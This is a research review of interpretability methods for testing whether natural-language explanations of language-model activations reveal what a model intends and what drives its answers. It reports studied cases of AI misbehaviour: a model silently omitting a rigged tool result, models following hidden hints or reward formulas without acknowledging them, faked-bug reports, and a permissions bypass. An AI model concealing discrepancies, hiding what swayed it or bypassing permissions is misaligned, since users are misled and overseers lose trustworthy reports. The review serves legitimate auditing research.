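Lindsey also tested whether a model can tell what it meant to say. The researcher asked the model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the activations before the reply, the model often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the reply did not have a similar effect. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

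The model's answer therefore depends partly on its state before the word appeared, not only on rereading the text. Lindsey suggests that the model checks whether the word fits what its earlier activations predicted. If so, the check can't distinguish a state's content from the model's attitude toward that content. The model never formed an intention to say "bread", but it reported one because "bread" was present in the right place. The vector may also contain more than the concept, since Lindsey took it from moments when the model was about to talk about bread.

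In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and wrote the option it didn't prefer into its reply. Immediately afterward, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens. It was much weaker when they wrote in the preferred option, a factual error or a wrong statement of someone else's preference. In 88 percent of cases, the model still went on to argue for the option it had been given. A state can therefore reflect a conflict with the model's preferences without indicating that the model will act on that conflict.

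### The tool that returned 492

The distinction between noticing and intending matters most in a case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also instructed the model to report results accurately. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

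According to the NLA's explanations, the model had worked out 491 in advance and returned to that answer instead of using the tool's. References to deception and something being incorrect appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore interpret them as the model registering a discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. They also used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the original problem. When it answered, the model drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more on its own.

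The order of computation supports their interpretation of the number. The model computes the activation at the answer token only after choosing that token, so the activation could not have influenced the choice.

But we also need to explain why the model didn't mention the discrepancy with the tool's output. Although the answer 491 is correct, it could mislead the user about what the tool returned, and the model could still have corrected that impression after giving the number. The state at the answer token came early enough to affect whether it did. The state could therefore be part of an intention to leave the discrepancy out, even though it can't be part of a plan to write 491.

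The absence of deception words at earlier tokens is also fairly weak evidence, since an NLA reads one layer and often leaves things out. Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar case from the Opus 4.6 audit, in which the model silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value. The J-lens showed "hiding" at the start of the tool call and "secret" just after the wrong output appeared. Gurnee and colleagues attribute "hiding" to the system prompt's description of tool calls as private. This is plausible, since the error had not yet happened and the model could hardly have been planning to hide it. "Secret" could have the same source, or it could be an early sign of concealment.

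### Telling the readings apart

Each of the possible readings of the deception words at the answer token makes a different prediction:

| Reading | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The system prompt's secrecy suggested them | They fade when the passage about hidden outputs is gone, even if the tool is still wrong |
| The model noticed that the numbers differ | They also appear when a researcher writes 491 into the reply |
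| The model intends to mislead the user | Related states appear before the misleading step and fade when misleading the user would be pointless |
| The verbalizer guessed | Probes for deception, built without the NLA, find nothing at that token |

Timing is the easiest of these to examine, but it can mislead. A state that appears before an action may be a prediction or a worry rather than a plan. If sampling leads Opus 4.6 to answer 491 in some runs and 492 in others after identical text, the activations before the answer are also identical, so a plan can't be present beforehand only in the runs that misreport the tool's result. The shared state can at most make one answer more likely than the other.

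Matched instructions would help separate the effect of the model's aim from the effect of the prompt's wording. One system prompt could tell the model to report the tool's output and not its own answer, and another could tell it to report its own answer and not the tool's output. The prompts use nearly the same words, but 491 breaks only the first instruction. If deception words appeared at 491 under the first prompt but not the second, they would depend on what the model was supposed to do and could not be a simple reaction to two different numbers. The model might still only be noticing that it had broken an instruction.

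A researcher could test for an intention to mislead by changing what the model stands to gain. For example, the prompt could state that the user sees every tool output. Hiding the discrepancy would then be pointless, so an intention to hide it should weaken, but the model could still notice that the numbers differ. Lindsey's reward prompts show that incentives can change activations even when the written text stays the same. However, this statement about the user would also remove the suggestion of secrecy, so the test needs another version in which the outputs are private but the model has no reason to hide them.

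Finally, researchers could write 491 into the reply themselves. They would learn nothing if the model would have written 491 anyway, because identical tokens produce identical activations whoever wrote them, so they would need a context in which the model normally reports 492. If the deception words still appeared at 491, the model noticing the mismatch would be enough to explain them. If they didn't appear, the words would be more likely to be related to the model's own choice. But they might also be absent because the model treated 491 as an accident, as Lindsey's models did with "bread", rather than as a deception.

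## Whether the described state drives behaviour

An explanation can correctly describe what an activation represents, and even the model's aim, but still be wrong about what the activation does. For example, an auditor who concludes that a model deleted its logs because it wanted to avoid detection is claiming both that the model had this aim and that the aim caused the deletion.

A probe can't support the claim that a described state drives behaviour, since models hold information they don't use. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so an activation carries leftover information from earlier steps. It may also hold information that would help with some continuations of the text but not with the current one. A probe can find all of this because it is trained to match labels, regardless of what later layers do with the activation.

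The causal criterion is stricter. If an explanation is right about a state's effect, changing the state should change the output as the explanation predicts. An arbitrary change isn't enough, because damaging almost any activation changes the output in some way. If the model ends the carrot couplet on "rabbit" because it planned to, replacing the plan with one for "mouse" should produce a sensible line that ends on "mouse".

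### Necessity, sufficiency and mediation

A state is *necessary* for an output if removing the state changes the output. It is *sufficient* if adding it to a run that lacked it produces the output. It *mediates* the effect of something earlier, such as a word in the prompt, on the output if that effect passes through the state.

Suppose a model stores its planned rhyme, "rabbit", at two tokens and can use either copy. Deleting one copy doesn't change the output, so neither is necessary, though each is sufficient. A state can also be necessary without being sufficient. The model might not rhyme at all unless it represents the text as verse, but that representation alone doesn't make it write "rabbit".

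To test whether the state mediates the prompt's effect, a researcher changes the prompt but holds the state at its original value. Suppose that changing "carrot" to another word changes the rhyme in 80 of 100 couplets, but in only 20 when the state is held fixed. Then about three-quarters of the effect passes through the state.

### Neuron labels

Huang and colleagues ran one of the first strict tests of this kind, using labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Their *observational mode* tests whether a neuron is active on all the text its label covers and on no other text. Their *intervention mode* tests whether the labelled concept affects the model's output through that neuron.

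The observational test used 300 labels sampled from the small group with the highest confidence under the original method. On average, the neurons were active on 64 percent of the examples that their labels covered, and the labels covered 50 percent of the text on which the neurons were active. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a mention of Wednesday but not to a mention of Thursday.

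Within this group, the original confidence score had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.1). The score was based on only ten passages per neuron. If a neuron responds to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", ten passages will rarely include "2001", so the score will rarely reflect the mistake.

The intervention mode uses an *interchange intervention*, which runs the model on one prompt while giving a neuron the value it had on another. The label passes if

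$$\tau\big(M_{a\leftarrow z}(b)\big)=\tau\big(M(s)\big),\qquad z=a(s)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $b$ the prompt it is processing, $s$ the other prompt, $z$ the value of neuron $a$ on $s$, and $\tau$ the part of the output that matters for the task. For example, $b$ could be "The year after 2023 is" and $s$ "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, setting it to $z$ while the model processes $b$ should make the model answer 2001.

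Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons' labels can be used to identify the ones that drive behaviour, on tasks such as changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. They replaced increasing shares of a layer's neurons, starting with those whose labels best matched the concept. For most tasks, this worked no better than choosing neurons at random. Choosing neurons by labels about numbers worked better than random choice, but much worse than choosing the neurons whose activity most closely tracked the concept in the test inputs. The layer therefore contained relevant neurons that were missed when choosing by label. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

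They concluded that single neurons are probably the wrong unit. Researchers now more often intervene on directions, which can capture content spread across many neurons, as in the swap of Texas for California described earlier. With an NLA, researchers can derive the direction from the explanation itself.

### Steering with an edited explanation

With an NLA's reconstructor, a researcher can rewrite an explanation and see what the rewrite does to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pass the original explanation $z$ and the edited one $z'$ through the reconstructor, take the difference, and add it to the activation $h$:

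$$\Delta=\mathrm{AR}(z')-\mathrm{AR}(z),\qquad h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

Subtracting the two reconstructions removes most of what the texts have in common. At a strength of $\alpha=0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

For the carrot couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation, then added the difference only at the line break. At strengths of 0.5 and above, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked in only about half of the samples, and some of the others were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

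They also tried replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited explanation. In Opus 4.6, this did not change the rhyme. The model apparently doesn't need this activation to produce "rabbit", even though a strong enough push there can change the ending. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where earlier work had located the planning, so the NLA for Opus 4.6 may read the wrong layer.

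The couplet is also limited as evidence because the edited explanation contains the word "mouse". The added vector might make the model more likely to write "mouse" in any text, whether or not it had planned a rhyme.

A second experiment avoids this. The system prompt contains a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asks for a random odd integer. Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number without the formula, but with it the model almost always gives an even one and never mentions the reward. The researchers took explanations from the token that closes the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty", so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized". They averaged the resulting difference vector over five explanations and added it at that token. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. Every answer was still a number.

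This is stronger evidence because the model doesn't go on to write the substituted word. To get from "penalty" to an odd number, the model has to work out what the penalty implies for its answer.

But the behaviour is fragile. It varied with the size of the reward in the formula and with small numerical details of the computation, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The model also gives an odd number by default, so a vector that only erased the reward would have much the same effect as one that reversed it. To distinguish the two, the researchers could make the formula penalise even numbers and edit "penalty" to "reward". Reversing the penalty should make the model start giving even numbers, but only erasing it wouldn't.

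### Whether the edit acts as a new instruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the reward experiment as evidence that the explanation captures the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading. Because the added vector carries the content of the edit, the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that a state at that token can affect which number the model chooses, but not whether that state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain output.

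Their objection also raises the question of whether the original explanation was true. Steering adds something to the activation, so it might work even if the activation never held what the explanation described. One control would be to make the same edit where the claim is known to be false. The researchers could remove the formula from the prompt, write "even is rewarded" into the explanation themselves, and build a vector from that. If the vector steered the model just as well on the original prompt, successful steering would not show whether the original explanation was right.

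Removing the state would be a better test than adding to it, because removal introduces no new instruction. The researchers could reduce the activation along the reward direction to its level when the prompt contains no formula. If the even answers then stopped, that would show the model needed the state to produce them.

To narrow down what kind of state it is, the researchers could ask the model after the edit which numbers the formula rewards. The answer should change if the edit altered a representation of the rule, but not if it altered only a disposition to write odd numbers. A belief about the rule would be harder to separate from a representation of what the prompt states, because editing either would change the answer. Separating them would require a prompt that gives the model a reason to think the formula is fake. This should weaken a belief in the reward, but a representation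 of the instructions would still include it.

Šekrst and Geld recommend the method as a routine check on claims about a state's purpose. The auditor edits the claim and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it does, the auditor steers the model with the difference between the original and new reconstructions, then checks whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

### Swapping concepts in silent reasoning

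The J-lens lets researchers intervene without a written explanation, as in the swap that made Sonnet 4.5 say "Rugby" instead of "Soccer". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the same kind of swap to test whether J-lens vectors also drive reasoning that the model never writes down.

| Task | Swap | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
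| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | "spider" for "ant" | 8 | 6 |
| Second line after "The soldier marched into the night" | "fight" for "light" | "the coming fight" | "the morning light" |
| Opposite of "small", asked in Chinese | English "big" for "long" | Chinese word for "big" | Chinese word for "long" |
| Choice of A or B after a happy outcome from A | "repeat" for "switch" | A | B |

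The rhyme is the closest parallel to the carrot couplet, and it has the same weakness, because the vector for "light" makes the model more likely to write "light". But the swap also changed the word before "light" from "coming" to "morning", as one would expect if the model were writing towards a planned ending. In the last task, the opposite swap after a sad outcome changed the choice from B to A.

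On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, swapping that step produced the matching new answer in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. However, the vector for "spider" might already contain some of "8", in which case the swap could change the answer directly, without the model reasoning from the animal to its number of legs. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17 percent earlier, so the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number.

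A further check is to use the same swap in several questions. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. A swap that only inserted one particular answer could not have produced all three. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space.

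Gurnee and colleagues then tested for mediation as they had with the model's reports, by splitting a vector for each intermediate concept into its J-space component and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer in 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When they held the concept's J-space coordinates fixed, swapping the remainder changed the answer in 6 percent of trials. Most of the remainder's effect had therefore passed through the J-space.

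### Content that is readable but unused

The same methods can reveal content that a model represents but doesn't use for a given task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whether the model had to name a passage's language, name a famous author in that language, continue the passage, or say whether it switched languages partway through. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens. The model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence.

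The result shows that the model can continue the text without this particular representation, though it must still use some information about the language to write Spanish. An explanation that mentioned Spanish would be right about the content in all four tasks, but it would be wrong in two of them if it added that this state produced the answer.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a passage barely changed. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, perhaps because it could store intermediate results in the text.

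The swaps also work in some much smaller models. In an independent replication, they changed 38 to 49 percent of the correct answers given by three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. The success rate was highest in a model that had not been trained as an assistant. In two versions of GPT-2, the intermediate step was readable in 13 of 22 correct answers, but no swap changed an answer. GPT-2 may not use what the lens reads, or the lens vectors may have matched its representations too poorly to have an effect, since they captured no more of its activations than expected by chance. The samples were small, with 7 to 37 correct answers per model.

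### Training on hypothetical reflections

If a model reasons silently with representations of things it could say, changing what it would say if asked should change how it behaves when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by training Claude Haiku 4.5 on written reflections. They stopped tasks at a random turn and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" Haiku wrote the reflections as answers to these questions, with principles in its context from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model on the reflections alone.

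The researchers never asked the model for a reflection during the evaluation. In one benchmark, they placed the model in transcripts where an agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one, then asked it for a progress report. In the other, they gave it a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. They scored dishonesty from 0 to 1. They also removed the J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training, such as "honestly" and "truth".

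| Average dishonesty score | Faked bug | Deceptive role |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original model, vectors removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training, vectors removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

For the faked bug, training improved the score by 0.18, but by only 0.03 with the vectors removed, so the vectors account for most of the improvement. Removing them didn't make the original model any less honest. For the deceptive role, removing the vectors did make the original model worse. Training still improved the score by 0.25 without them, compared with 0.33 with them, so they account for only about a quarter of the improvement.

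If an auditor found "honest" in the trained model's J-space while the model was reporting on the bug, they would have good reason to think that this representation affected the report. On the second benchmark, the same word would be a much less complete explanation.

### A model's own stated reasons

Models can also explain their own answers when asked, and researchers have begun to compare these stated reasons with the activations behind the answers. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, have another language model list the concepts that an explanation cites. They then test each concept inside the model that answered. The faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts that pass:

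$$F=\frac{\text{number of cited concepts that pass the test}}{\text{number of cited concepts}}$$

The meaning of the score depends on the version of the test. The probing version tests only whether the concept can be read from the activations. The importance version tests whether the model uses the concept, by removing the concept's direction in increasing amounts and measuring how the probability of the model's answer changes.

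Bhan and colleagues used the probing version for questions with an intermediate step, such as "Which country did the director of the film *Persona* come from?" A model that answers "Sweden" might explain that Ingmar Bergman directed the film. The researchers used Patchscopes to look for Bergman in the activations at the film's title. Even when the four models they tested answered correctly, the researchers found the right intermediate step in only 48 to 65 percent of cases.

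Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes take a shortcut, such as a direct association between *Persona* and Sweden. If so, the explanation "because Bergman was Swedish" would state a true fact but misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Patchscopes may also have missed a representation of Bergman that was there. It can also wrongly detect one, by recovering the film's title from the activation and inferring the director from it.

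They applied the importance version to the classification of news articles and legal documents. When the models classified correctly, between 53 and 96 percent of the cited concepts passed. The scores didn't rise steadily with model size. Gemma-2-9B scored 96 percent on news but 56 percent on legal documents, so a model's score on one task doesn't reliably predict its score on another.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) compares the causes of a model's answer with the causes of its explanation. It uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, to estimate how much different parts of the model contribute to each. Its Causal Faithfulness score is higher when the two patterns of contributions are more consistent. Among models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, those with alignment training tended to give more faithful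 and more plausible explanations.

Bhan and colleagues object that methods like this ignore what the parts represent. The same layer could hold "Bergman" when the model answers and "Fellini" when it explains itself, and the two patterns would still match. A match makes it more likely that the explanation draws on the same computation as the answer, but it doesn't show that the explanation describes that computation correctly.

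### Misleading results in either direction

An intervention can succeed for the wrong reason if it puts the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. Later layers were not trained on such states, so their response may be poor evidence of normal behaviour. Yeo and colleagues warn against judging faithfulness from such unnatural examples. Interchange interventions reduce the problem by using values from real runs, but a value from one prompt can still be unusual in combination with the activations of another.

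A random vector of the same length is a useful but weak control, because most random directions may have little effect on the model. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, a direction fitted to the real labels had a much larger effect than a random one, but a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced most of that effect. A better control is an edit that is meaningful but irrelevant, such as changing the couplet's explanation from "children's verse" to "folk song".

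Researchers who intervene at the wrong layer can miss the state's effect or mistake another effect for it. If they intervene before the model has formed the state, or after other layers have read it, they could wrongly conclude that the state has no effect. In the last few layers, J-lens vectors mostly represent the word that the model is about to write, so swapping "rabbit" for "mouse" there would change the output even if the model had never planned a rhyme.

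Backup pathways can hide a real effect, because when researchers remove the part of a model that normally produces an output, a second part can take over and produce the same output. In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) generated explanations of how GPT-2 Small chooses the right name in test sentences. In one sentence, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands someone a drink, and the model correctly continues with "Mary". The explanations cite six attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. By Mahale's measure, the six heads were fully sufficient for the answer, but removing them reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 22 percent. Mahale attributes this result to backups.

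Backup heads are a plausible reason, since earlier work found them for this task in the same model. But removing six random heads reduced the preference by 29 percent, and the random heads scored almost the same as the cited ones on the combined measure (35.6 against 36.0 percent). The sufficiency figure also comes from adding up each head's estimated contribution, without running the model on those heads alone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for backups, or for anything special about the cited heads.

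Researchers can guard against backup copies of a concept by changing it everywhere it might be stored, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they swapped J-lens vectors at every token. But a broader intervention moves the model further from its normal states and provides less evidence about any single activation. If replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" at every token changed the rhyme, the model would have used "rabbit" somewhere, but not necessarily at the line break that the explanation describes.

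## Whether the explanation reports what changed the answer

A state can drive a model's behaviour without being identified as a cause in any explanation. Suppose a user adds "A professor thinks the answer is D" to a multiple-choice question, and the model answers D. An auditor wants to know whether the model would have answered D without that sentence. The auditor can't tell from the transcript, or from an explanation that mentions a professor and the letter D.

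### Noticing, influence and a changed answer

The model may have noticed the hint, the hint may have influenced it, and it may have needed the hint to give this answer. Some invented figures show how these differ:

| | Chance of answering D without the hint | Chance with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model only notices the hint | 5% | 5% |
| The hint influences the model | 5% | 30% |
| The hint changes the answer | 5% | 90% |

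A probe or an explanation could pick up the hint in all three cases, because the model represents it each time. To find out whether the answer would have been different, someone has to rerun the question without the hint, preferably several times because the model samples its answers. Even a rerun can mislead if the prompt contains two hints for D, because removing either one may change nothing, although the model would have answered B with neither.

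Models often don't acknowledge what influenced their answers. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two models real-life moral disputes, with and without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of a DeepSeek model from 72.3 to 62.5 percent and that of Gemma-4-E4B from 76.2 to 72.6 percent. DeepSeek acknowledged the suggestion in 113 of 500 sampled responses, and Gemma in only 4 of 500. The researchers also held a response fixed and compared the probabilities of each next word under the two prompts, which revealed smaller effects. For example, the suggestion made Gemma more likely to write that it would "choose", rather than "determine", whether the author was in the wrong.

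### A wrong mark on the last question

Bazzani and Mossing built a test that an NLA can pass only by revealing whether a hint changed the answer. Qwen3-8B reads 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks the correct option in the first 30, which gives the model a reason to rely on the square, but marks a wrong option in the last.

The researchers had the model answer the last question five times with the misleading mark and five times without it, and dropped cases where fewer than four of the five answers agreed. They counted the model as influenced if it chose the marked option with the mark and the correct one without it, and as not influenced if it gave the same wrong answer in both conditions. This left 438 cases of each type, matched for difficulty.

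Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each case was influenced, based on an NLA explanation of the activation at the last square. It didn't see the rerun, but it saw 48 other explanations labelled "influenced" or "not influenced". The score is the AUROC, the chance that the judge gives a random influenced case a higher probability of influence than a random uninfluenced one, so guessing would score 0.5.

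An earlier test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looks similar but is much easier. It also uses about 30 questions with black squares, but the squares mark either all the correct answers or only wrong ones, and the explanation has to reveal which. Anyone who knows the answers can check this from the text. In the newer test, both types of case have the same pattern of marks and end in a wrong answer, so they differ in what the model would have done without the last mark.

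Scores on the newer test levelled off early in training. They also didn't improve when Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer more layers or earlier positions, or when they rewarded true claims, possibly because the activation comes too early. At the last square, the model has not yet answered, and it has not read all the options unless the square is on the final one.

### Removing a shortcut

Denamganaï read the activation later, just before the model wrote its answer. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered questions from two standard sets, MMLU and WMDP, with a single letter and no written reasoning. The hint was a professor's opinion, a metadata field containing the answer, a supposedly hidden grading function, or a message with the answer and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system.

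For each case where a hint changed the answer, Denamganaï made a control in which the same hint pointed to the answer the model had given without it. In both versions, the transcript shows a hint for a letter, then that letter as the answer.

In this design, a judge who knows the subject could score well without learning anything about the model, by calling a hint decisive whenever it points to a wrong option. This works because hints that changed the answer always pointed to a wrong option, whereas control hints pointed to the model's own answer, which was usually right. On MMLU, Qwen had 95 cases of each type, and its own answer was right in 60 of the controls. The judge would therefore classify all 95 changed answers and those 60 controls correctly, or 155 of 190 cases (82 percent).

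Denamganaï removed the shortcut of always calling the hint decisive by adding a second score. This score covered only cases where the hint pointed to a wrong option, and it gave equal weight to cases where the hint was decisive and cases where it was not. Always calling the hint decisive then scores exactly 0.5. A stricter version used only questions that the model got wrong without a hint, so that both types of case contained the same questions.

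| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a probe on the activation, MMLU | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| AUROC of a probe on the activation, WMDP | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Explanations that mention a hint | 0 of 465 | 0 of 630 |

The table covers all cases, so the probes could have been using the shortcut. In the stricter version on MMLU, Qwen's probe still scored 0.84, but on only 14 questions. Denamganaï also chose the position where the probe worked best out of nine, which makes the scores somewhat too high.

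The NLA's explanations described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. A judge used them to decide whether the hint drove the answer or the answer was the model's own. They closed at most 8 percent of the gap between the judge's score with unrelated explanations and a perfect score. Answers from an activation oracle and tokens from the logit lens did no better. At the last token of the hint, Qwen's explanations did mention what the hint contained, but they did so equally for hints that changed the answer and hints that didn't, so they didn't show whether the hint had affected the answer.

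It is less clear what the probe detected. A model is probably less certain when a hint contradicts its own judgement, so a probe for uncertainty could separate many of these cases. The activation contains information that correlates with the hint's effect, but the model may not represent the hint as the cause of its answer.

### An independent audit

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood reports similar results for opinion questions, which have no correct answer and so don't allow Denamganaï's shortcut. Sood ran two models with and without pressure towards one option, and counted a model as swayed if its answer moved to that option. The pressure was a user's stated preference, a survey in which most people had chosen the option, or four earlier questions whose answers were all the same letter.

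A simple classifier then tried to recover three facts from the words in the NLA explanations. On a set of international survey questions, it recovered the model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Where Sood could measure the direction of the pressure, the classifier recovered that well too, at 0.81 and 0.92. It did much worse on whether the pressure had changed the answer:

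| Source of the prediction | User's preference | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| NLA explanation | 0.601 | 0.577 |
| Model's answer alone | 0.616 | 0.579 |
| Probe on the activation | 0.683 | 0.859 |

The explanations were no more useful than the answer itself. This finding comes from one researcher's blog post about two small NLAs, and the probe's lead is large only for the survey. A classifier that looks at words and word pairs could also miss a point that a person would understand. On another dataset, the explanations scored between 0.83 and 0.92, but that dataset contains only 32 distinct claims, so Sood suspects that similar wording made the task easier. Still, the results agree with Denamganaï's, even though Sood used different questions and a different scoring method.

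Sood avoided language-model judges after one failed a test. Sood added an unusual word to every explanation from a swayed run, then showed the judge pairs of explanations and asked it to pick the one from the swayed run. The judge picked correctly only 43 percent of the time for the Qwen NLA and 70.5 percent for the Gemma NLA. However, noticing the word wouldn't help a judge that couldn't learn which outcome it went with. The 48 labelled examples in Bazzani and Mossing's test let their judge learn this.

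### Predicting the effect of an edit

Hints are a narrow case, because the researcher already knows which part of the prompt might matter. A broader test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do with a different prompt. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a person would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The explanation is precise if the model's answers match such expectations. Chen and colleagues found that precision did not correlate with plausibility.

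In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied this test to activation readers, using behaviour that nobody had planted. They sampled 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the highest value is 11. Renaming the parameters to `a` and `b` reduced this to 1 of 30.

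The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability of each claim, either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to a tool that reads activations. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B:

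| Evidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and when GPT-5.5 made the predictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the NLA than without it (0.654 versus 0.793).

The tools affected the predictions, sometimes for the worse. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel, so Gemma used "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations described examples of famous streamers, which is plausible because xQc is one. Opus therefore predicted that changing the default would make no difference, but Gemma stopped using "xqc" after the change. Without the NLA, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

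The explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues found an explanation stating that the prompt text caused the behaviour for only three of 479 true claims (0.6 percent). Weaker clues appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, but they barely improved predictions made from the transcript.

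The same tools had helped in earlier tests on models with planted secrets. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a planted secret shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, which an auditor can look for. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out in an explanation.

Sometimes the cause is also easy to guess. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with NLAs, left out the causes, and asked two older Claude models for five hypotheses each. For the tool that returned 492, both models named the reported cause first in all ten attempts. For the carrot couplet, one model included planning ahead among its first three guesses in eight of ten attempts, and the other did so in all ten.

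An auditor who can rerun the model doesn't need a tool to predict the result, so this test is a proxy for cases where no clean rerun is possible. The test also covers mostly simple behaviour, and more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer representations. But claims about a model's beliefs often imply a counterfactual too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an audit's finding that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the permissions had it not viewed doing so as legitimate. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive evidence.

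### Missing from the activation, or not worth reporting

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations carry little information about counterfactuals, which would explain both their own flat scores and why none of the tools helped Karvonen and colleagues. This is partly true by definition, since what the model would have answered without the hint is a fact about a different run. But an activation could still hold enough information to infer that answer, for example that the model itself favours B and the hint points to D.

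The probes suggest that some such information is present, so missing information can't fully explain why the NLAs that Denamganaï and Sood tested didn't mention it. Missing information may still explain the results for Qwen3-8B at the last black square. A probe trained on the same 876 cases would help settle whether it does.

The other diagnosis is that the information is present but training doesn't reward the verbalizer for reporting it. If the hint's effect accounts for 0.1 percent of the variance among activations, mentioning it would raise the FVE by only about 0.001. Sood tested this by adding a sentence to each explanation that correctly stated whether the user's opinion had moved the model. The reconstruction was no better than with a sentence stating the opposite, and it was worse with either of them than with an unrelated sentence. This is consistent with the diagnosis, but the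 reconstructor's training data probably contained no such sentences, so it may not have learned to use them.

Im and colleagues provide indirect evidence that reconstruction is the wrong target. They trained a small network to edit a model's activations so that a run with the suggestion would resemble one without it, or the reverse. When they trained the network to match the other run's activations, it recovered 20.4 percent of the difference in the DeepSeek model's output probabilities. When they trained it to match the output probabilities directly, it recovered 47.8 percent, even though the edited activations were further from the other run's. With Gemma, matching activations could make the outputs less similar than making no edit. The part of an activation that matters most for the answer can therefore contribute little to reconstruction.

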